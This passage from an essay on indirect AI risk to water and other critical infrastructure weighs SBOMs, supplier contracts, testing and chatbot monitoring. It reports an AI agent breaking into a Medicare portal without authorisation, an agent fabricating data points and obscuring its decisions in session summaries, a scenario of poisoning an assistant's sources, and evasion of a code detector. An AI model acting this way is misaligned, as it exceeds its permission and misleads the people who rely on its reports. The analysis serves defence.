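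The evidence about written analysis is weaker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. Because the outcome is the same for every model, a high correlation is unsurprising. Two forecasters who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The figures therefore don't measure how much of the correlation comes from shared bias, and they don't establish that a water board would gain little by asking two consultants for demand forecasts.

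### The case that nothing much has changed

A sceptical control engineer could accept most of this and still deny that AI has made infrastructure more dangerous. She would argue that a well-designed plant keeps its safety functions separate from office systems and applies the same tests to a program no matter who or what wrote it. She would add that people have always made mistakes, and that AI may find more faults than it introduces.

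Separation is her best argument, because a chatbot cannot disable a hard-wired pressure switch. But some small waterworks may have no such switch, and a switch can only stop a pump, not keep the town supplied.

Her point about tests is also right, if testing keeps up with the amount of code. If a chatbot lets a contractor write three times as much code and nobody hires another reviewer, each line gets a third of the review time it used to.

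AI-assisted work should be judged against human error, and the comparison may well favour AI. No field study seems to have compared faults in AI-assisted and unaided control projects after the same review. But the risk also depends on whether failures happen together. Suppose each of 100 water works has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure, always from a local mistake. The region can expect one failure a year, and neighbouring works can send tankers and crews. Now suppose AI tools halve the chance at every works, but all the remaining failures come from one shared fault. The region can expect half as many failures, but once in 200 years, on average, all 100 works fail together and no neighbour can help.

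That is an extreme case, but it shows how both sides can be right. AI can make each plant safer and still make a regional disaster more likely. A company that runs one plant would reasonably accept this trade-off, while a government responsible for the whole region might not.

The claim that AI finds more faults than it adds is plausible for software in general. Language models can search code for weaknesses far faster than people can, and AI review already prompts many fixes to the Linux kernel. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security, and research into secure code generation came fifth in importance. Their report, *AI Security Priorities*, warns that AI-generated code can spread vulnerable software at scale, but it also recommends using AI to audit systems. Its findings are expert opinion, not a count of faults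 added and removed, and several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

In operational technology, an AI can find a fault in a controller in an afternoon, but the plant may have to wait months for an outage before it can install the fix. An attacker who finds the same fault can exploit it in the meantime. The delay also slows the arrival of AI-written code, so it could raise or lower the overall risk.

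### Does AI spread slowly where safety matters?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason for calm in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, because complex models are hard to test for every situation and regulators often demand evidence. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for an early warning.

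Their argument about safety-critical work mainly concerns formal deployment. They define adoption as a decision by an individual, team or firm to use a technology, so an operator who consults a chatbot at night would count as an adopter. But their evidence comes from systems that organisations chose to use and regulators could inspect. They also expect a system to prove itself in less critical work before anyone gives it access to consequential decisions. Nobody makes that choice about a chatbot that wrote thirty lines of a contractor's program, or a model that arrives in an update.

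Slow formal deployment might increase informal use. Some staff in the Australian interviews used public chatbots because approved tools were slow to arrive. A utility that is cautious about AI could therefore truthfully report low adoption and still have more shadow AI than a less cautious one.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set limit. Both work whether or not anyone knows that AI was involved. They also recommend giving each program only the access it needs and adding redundancy, though redundancy works well only if the duplicates don't share a fault.

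*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by oliviahelens to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but objects that they understate its overall impact. The slow spread that both sides accept is no evidence that AI stays out of the programs that control pumps.

### When a little AI is enough

Low adoption is reassuring only if risk grows in proportion to use. The risk from chatbot advice roughly does. If one question in 10,000 leads to a wrong setting that nobody catches, 20,000 questions a year will lead to about two such settings, and 200,000 will lead to about twenty.

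Other risks arise even if AI reaches only one critical point. Suppose an AI wrote only 20 of the 50,000 lines of code in a manufacturer's firmware, but those 20 decide what the controller does when it loses a sensor. If they are wrong, every plant with that controller has the fault. CrowdStrike's faulty file spread in much the same way, although no AI was involved.

| Route | How the risk mainly grows | Exception |
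|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | At a threshold, when AI writes shared firmware or a protective function | Scripts for single sites add risk roughly in proportion to their number |
| Staff advice from chatbots | In proportion to the number of questions that affect equipment | An agent that gains access to a controller can create a threshold |
| AI-generated analysis | In proportion to the number of decisions that rely on it | One wrong report can set a limit that many plants adopt |
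| Embedded AI | At a threshold, when a major supplier adds a model to a common product | Models trained separately for each plant add risk more gradually |

When equipment is duplicated, a second use of AI can add much more risk than an equal first use. If a chatbot writes the program for one of the town's pump controllers and a person writes the other, the programs may share fairly few faults. If the same chatbot later writes the second program too, β, the share of failures that disable both pumps together, probably rises. The first change might barely affect the chance of losing both pumps, while the second might multiply it several times.

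The original argument is therefore strongest for shared code and embedded AI. For chatbot advice, low use means low risk, provided the adoption rate measures actual use and not just the use managers know about. A regulator who watched only that rate would get a rough warning of the risk from chatbots but almost no warning of the risk from firmware.

### Accidents, tampering and misaligned models

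Nearly all the evidence so far concerns accidental errors. Deliberate tampering is different because an attacker can choose the fault. Tests may catch a random mistake, but an attacker who knows the usual tests can design a fault that passes them. The attacker can also pick a component that many plants share. Error rates from experiments with accidental errors are therefore a poor guide to tampering.

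Thapa and colleagues describe an invented power grid operator that uses a supplier's AI assistant. An attacker alters one of the sources the assistant searches, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible action. The person on duty is tired and short of time, so she may accept it. The attacker doesn't need to break into the grid's control system. The example shows how such an attack could work, but it isn't evidence that one has happened.

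A misaligned model acts against its developers' or users' intentions although nobody has tampered with it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this from an accident because the system works as designed or instructed, but the design or instruction failed to capture what the developer or user wanted. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning it is uncertain whether the true risk is above zero. They would put the main defences against both misuse and misalignment outside the model, for instance by hardening critical infrastructure.

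This suits operators because they can inspect their own pumps and pressure switches but can rarely inspect a supplier's model. A plan that relies on testing alone is much weaker against an attacker than against an accident.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website whose owner had not deployed the agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Early on 19 June it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

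Without an account or password, the agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public page. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything. The prime minister said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

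OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and confirmed that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The company named four agencies, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

None of the four indirect routes fits this case, because the agent came from outside, much as a human intruder would. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had not installed AI-written code, acted on a chatbot's advice or bought a product containing the agent. Nobody is known to have tampered with the agent. It used unauthorised means to pursue an ordinary research task, so the breach looks more like a model acting against its users' intentions than one giving a wrong answer.

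Health care is a critical sector, but this portal publishes statistics and controls no physical process. The breach is weak evidence about what an agent could do to a pump, which may sit behind several more barriers. But it does show that an organisation's decisions about AI don't determine whether AI affects its systems.

The incident is also good evidence that an agency's records can miss AI's involvement. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but the company didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. An official answering a survey in July would probably have said, in good faith, that AI had not affected the portal.

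## How can operators find and control AI they did not deploy?

Services Australia learned from an email that an AI agent had been inside its Medicare portal. A water utility that wants to find out sooner can question its suppliers, examine the software it buys and monitor its own network. These checks will never find everything, so it can also limit the damage a faulty program or wrong setting can do, whether a person or an AI produced it.

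### What the 2025 guidance asks of suppliers

The joint guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025 is mostly for operators considering their own AI system. About one of its 25 pages covers AI that suppliers build into their products, but that page is the most useful for an operator that never chose to use AI.

It advises operators to negotiate contracts that require the supplier to describe any AI features explicitly. The supplier should also provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), say where it hosts the models, and tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should control when AI features are on. They can also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and limit the use of their data for training.

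With such a contract, the hill town's works would have known that its SCADA update contained a model that ranks alarms, and could have left the feature off until a technician had tested it with sixty alarms at once.

The list of demands doesn't include notice before a supplier replaces a model, so an operator that relies on a cloud assistant should add that to the contract. The supplier may refuse, since the guidance is voluntary and a company with thousands of customers has little reason to rewrite its terms for a small town. A supplier that bought part of its product from someone else can also give an honest but wrong answer. The US nuclear regulator's 2016 call for vendors to document embedded digital devices had the same weakness.

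The guidance says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT, because they can fabricate plausible but false answers. That clearly rules out letting a chatbot set the pump's low-pressure cutoff itself. It applies less clearly to the operator who lowered the cutoff after reading a chatbot's answer, because she made the decision. For cases like hers, the guidance's more practical advice is to put AI recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes, and to train staff to check those recommendations against other instruments.

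Of the four indirect routes, the guidance covers embedded AI best. It partly covers staff use of chatbots, through its advice on training and network logs. It offers much less on AI-written code. It recommends safety thresholds and human intervention where AI is actively updating control logic, but the contractor's chatbot wrote the pump routine once and never ran at the plant. The guidance has a similar gap for AI-generated analysis. CISA warns that false information can mislead decision makers, but its main remedies are to test the AI system and log its outputs, and a board that receives a PDF has no system to test.

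One recommendation is for logs to record an AI's identity separately from those of people and ordinary machines. Investigators could then tell whether an engineer or the agent on her laptop changed a setting. This only works if the agent has its own account, which a privately installed agent won't have.

### What an SBOM contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is often compared to the list of ingredients on a food packet. CISA and 17 other organisations wrote the current baseline, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author and date, and eight describe each component.

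Suppose the firmware in the hill town's pump controller includes an invented component called tanklink, which passes tank levels to the operator's screen. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use to the water works |
|---|---|---|
| Name | tanklink | Tells staff what to ask about |
| Producer | Hillside Controls | Tells them whom to ask |
| Version | 3.2.0 | Separates faulty releases from repaired ones |
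| Identifiers | pkg:generic/tanklink@3.2.0 | Lets software look up known vulnerabilities |
| Hash value | 7c1e…9ab4 (shortened) | Acts as a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 | Says how to recalculate the fingerprint |
| Licence | Proprietary | Shows the terms of use |
| Dependency relationship | Pump controller firmware 8.1 needs tanklink | Shows which product a fault would affect |

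If a researcher finds a security flaw in tanklink 3.2.0, the works can search its SBOMs and know within minutes whether it is affected. But the entries in the table would be the same even if a coding assistant had written every line of tanklink. The producer would still be Hillside Controls, and the hash identifies a file but not how it was made. The "SBOM Tool Name" field names the program that generated the SBOM, not the tools used to write the software.

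CISA says that when a developer pastes in code from another project, the SBOM can list that project as a dependency so that its flaws remain traceable. This usually isn't possible for code from a chatbot, because it comes with no source project to list.

An SBOM is better at revealing a model inside a product, because AI systems count as components. Every new version of a product should have a new SBOM, so the works could compare the lists from before and after the SCADA update and notice an extra entry, even if the release notes never mentioned AI. But the baseline lets suppliers leave out files that aren't code, and a supplier might argue that a model's learned numbers are data. Cloud services also change so often that, as CISA acknowledges, issuing a new list each time could overwhelm both suppliers and customers.

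When a supplier leaves out information, it should say whether the information is unknown or withheld, because either answer is useful to a buyer. SBOMs will probably become easier to obtain, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include one in the technical documentation of products with digital elements.

### Bills of materials for AI

Several groups want to extend the SBOM to describe models and their training data. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of 50 elements. The list includes each model's producer, version and known limitations, the datasets behind it, and the outside services the system exchanges data with. WaterISAC passed the list on to water utilities in *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*.

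Some of these elements would help the hill town answer questions it can't answer now. A description of the training data might show that the supplier trained the virtual flow sensor only on data from new pumps, so the works would know to recheck the sensor as its own pumps wear. If two assistants from different vendors were listed as using the same model, an engineer would know not to treat one as an independent check on the other.

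But the list describes AI that is part of a product, not AI that helped to make it. It includes a question about how developers created any synthetic training data, but no equivalent question about program code. The pump-alternation routine would be no more visible in this document than in an ordinary SBOM.

The G7 elements are not mandatory, and Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, doubt that they can serve as a minimum. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, they object that some fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for two companies to fill in the same way. They also object that the G7 group did not involve a wide range of companies and researchers, as the original SBOM effort had. They want a smaller common core, and they want customers to demand it through contracts and procurement rules.

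The technical side is further along. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers extended SPDX, one of the two common SBOM formats, to cover datasets and training, and checked the result against six industry uses and an industrial case study. So suppliers already have a format for describing their models, but there is no agreement on which fields every customer can expect.

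Friedman and Leiserson are probably right to favor a smaller core of fields, at least for small utilities. A utility with three employees won't read 50 fields for each product. It needs to know which features use a model, whose model it is, where it runs and what happens when someone turns it off.

### Can anyone recognise AI-written code afterwards?

If suppliers don't say how they wrote their code, an operator probably can't rely on a detector to find out. The test by Wang and colleagues produced many false alarms, and newer tests are no more encouraging.

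Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, assembled two million pieces of code from people and 77 models. They trained detectors on short algorithmic programs in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and kinds of software as well. The best trained detector scored 43.1, below the 45.7 for random guessing, on macro-F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed AI code and false alarms.

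Unfamiliar kinds of software lowered detectors' scores more than unfamiliar languages did. Average scores fell from 63 when both were familiar to 20 when only the kind of software was new. A general language model did better without any special training, scoring 62 on a small sample, but that is still far too low to support an accusation against a contractor. In a separate test, the best detector labelled 58% of programs that combined human and AI work as entirely AI-written. A programmer who renames a chatbot's variables and adds her own lines produces this kind of mixture. Control code would probably be even harder to classify, because the nine languages tested included none made for PLCs.

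A high score can be just as misleading. *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (Rashid, Hira and Rath, November 2026) describes a classifier that sorted 336 industrial Python scripts, half written by models and half by people. The classifier used only short sequences of characters, and its score was perfect or nearly perfect in every test, even on scripts from models not represented in its training data.

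The researchers then looked for a simpler explanation. About 95% of the human scripts ended with a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line, and none of the AI-written ones did. A rule that checks only the last character of each file would therefore classify about 98% of the scripts correctly (all of the AI-written half and 95% of the human half).

Removing the formatting didn't solve the problem, because the two groups also contained different kinds of program. Three quarters of the human files came from software libraries and their tests, while the AI-written files were standalone scripts. The classifier could succeed by distinguishing test files from scripts. Rashid and colleagues conclude that its score did not show it had detected authorship, and they withdrew an earlier claim to have improved authorship detection.

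Such a detector could also fail easily in use, because many text editors add a newline whenever someone saves a file. A contractor could get a chatbot's routine classified as human-written just by opening and saving it. An operator shouldn't pay for a detector based on its accuracy figure unless the seller has tested it on human-written and AI-generated control programs of the same kind.

### Record the origin, or test the behaviour?

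A record made while the programmer is working avoids the guesswork. According to *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026), it would have to cover the model, the prompt, the tools and how closely a person reviewed the result, and no standard for this exists yet. Software companies already have standards for recording who carried out each step in building a program, but *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) points out that these don't capture what happens while an AI helps write it.

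Records also depend on people making them. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a large study of AI-written code on GitHub, could include only changes where the coding tool had left an explicit trace. Linux developers widely ignored their own disclosure rule. A missing label is therefore only weak evidence that a person wrote the code. Suppose AI wrote 40 of a contractor's 200 routines and she labelled 20 of those 40. Of the 180 unlabelled routines, 20 would be AI-written, or 11%, compared with 20% of all 200.

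Testing avoids this problem because it treats every program alike, though it can still miss situations that nobody thought of.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of both approaches together at Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory's program simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion reactor, and its developers follow strict nuclear quality rules. Coding agents built two new cases that compare the simulation with published experiments. For every change, contributors had to state how much AI was involved and provide a log of the session. Every change also had to go through the full set of tests, whatever its origin, and be reviewed by a person other than its author.

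In the first case, the agent left a term out of an equation, repeating an ambiguity in its source paper. As a result, the simulation overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Human review and extensive testing found the error, but automatic checks alone did not. In the second case, the agent made up some of the data points it was supposed to read from a graph and expressed no doubt about them, and a person had to redo the work.

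The AI-written session summaries in the records shortened or obscured some of the agents' decisions, and the agents neglected written instructions in long sessions. Bhave and colleagues therefore recommend automatic checks that enforce the record-keeping when a developer submits a change.

This was a small trial run by the people who designed the scheme. The software also differs from plant control software because each case had experimental results to check it against. Still, nothing in the account suggests that a label exposed either error. Labels may have helped indirectly, since the scheme calls for closer review where AI did more of the work.

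An operator with a limited budget should put testing first. Origin records are still worth adding. Unlike testing, they can show the town's engineer that both pump controllers may share a model's mistake, and they can show a contractor which customers to call if a popular model turns out to mishandle reset buttons. A note with the model's name, the date, the routines it helped with and the reviewer's name would be enough for both purposes.

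### Staff chatbots: monitor, block or replace?

CISA recommends that operators log connections to AI services, track which person and device sends data out, scan prompts for sensitive data, and inspect the replies. Like the Australian employers' monitoring, these measures help more against leaks than against bad advice from AI. Several of the companies that contributed to the guidance sell network monitoring products, but the recommendations are reasonable.

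Blocking AI is cheaper, but Bhave and colleagues, like the Australian employers, worry that a ban leads people to hide their AI use. Neither group measured whether this happens.

Even without a measurement, we can say that a ban would backfire if it moved more risky chatbot exchanges to phones than monitoring would leave. Suppose staff would have 100 such exchanges each month without any controls. If monitoring stops a share *m*, 100(1 − *m*) remain. If the works bans chatbots instead and a share *f* moves to phones, 100*f* remain. The ban leaves fewer risky exchanges if *f* is less than 1 − *m*.

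Suppose monitoring would stop 80% of leaks of drawings. A ban would then do worse if more than a fifth of the uploads moved to phones. If monitoring would stop only 5% of wrong advice, a ban would do better unless nearly everyone switched to phones. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that the risk of driving people to use AI secretly is a stronger argument against bans when the concern is leaks than when it is bad advice.

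The calculation leaves out the benefits lost when an operator bans chatbots. Chatbots give useful answers, and managers who can see the questions workers ask may learn that a procedure is confusing or an alarm keeps tripping. After an accident, investigators can examine the logs of a chatbot on the company's network, but they may never learn that a worker used one on a phone.

An approved chatbot keeps some of these benefits. A utility could give it the site's manuals and its register of protective settings, so that staff who ask about the low-pressure cutoff see the reason for the 10 psi limit. Setting this up costs money, and somebody has to keep the documents current. Approval could also lead staff to trust the answers too much.

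The hill town would probably do best to provide an approved chatbot for office work and require a second person to check the reason for a protective setting's existing value before approving any change to it. The rule would apply wherever the idea for the change came from, including AI on an operator's own phone.

### Matching controls to routes

Consultants' reports need a different contract clause, one that requires a source for every figure that affects safety and a copy of every calculation the report mentions. A consultant who writes that night-time pressures "have been checked" would then have to hand over the readings. This is more useful than asking whether the consultant used AI, because the answer will soon be "yes" for nearly every report and doesn't help the operator identify which sentences to doubt.

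| Route | Control that best addresses it | Cost | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | Tests of what the program does, after every change and whoever wrote it, with a hard-wired cutoff behind it | Engineers' time, and interruptions to service during tests | Situations nobody tested, and mistakes shared between sites unless contractors record which model they used |
| Staff advice from chatbots | A second person's approval for changes to protective settings, plus an approved chatbot | Slower changes, a subscription and upkeep of the documents | Wrong answers that the second person also believes, and leaks through personal phones |
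| AI-generated analysis | A contract clause that requires sources and calculations for figures that affect safety | Higher consultants' fees, and time to check what they send | Figures that nobody recognised as important, and false images or reports from outsiders |
| Embedded AI | A contract clause on disclosure, notice of model changes and an off switch, plus a test with the feature off | Negotiation, and new tests after updates | AI that the supplier doesn't know about, and cloud models that change without notice |
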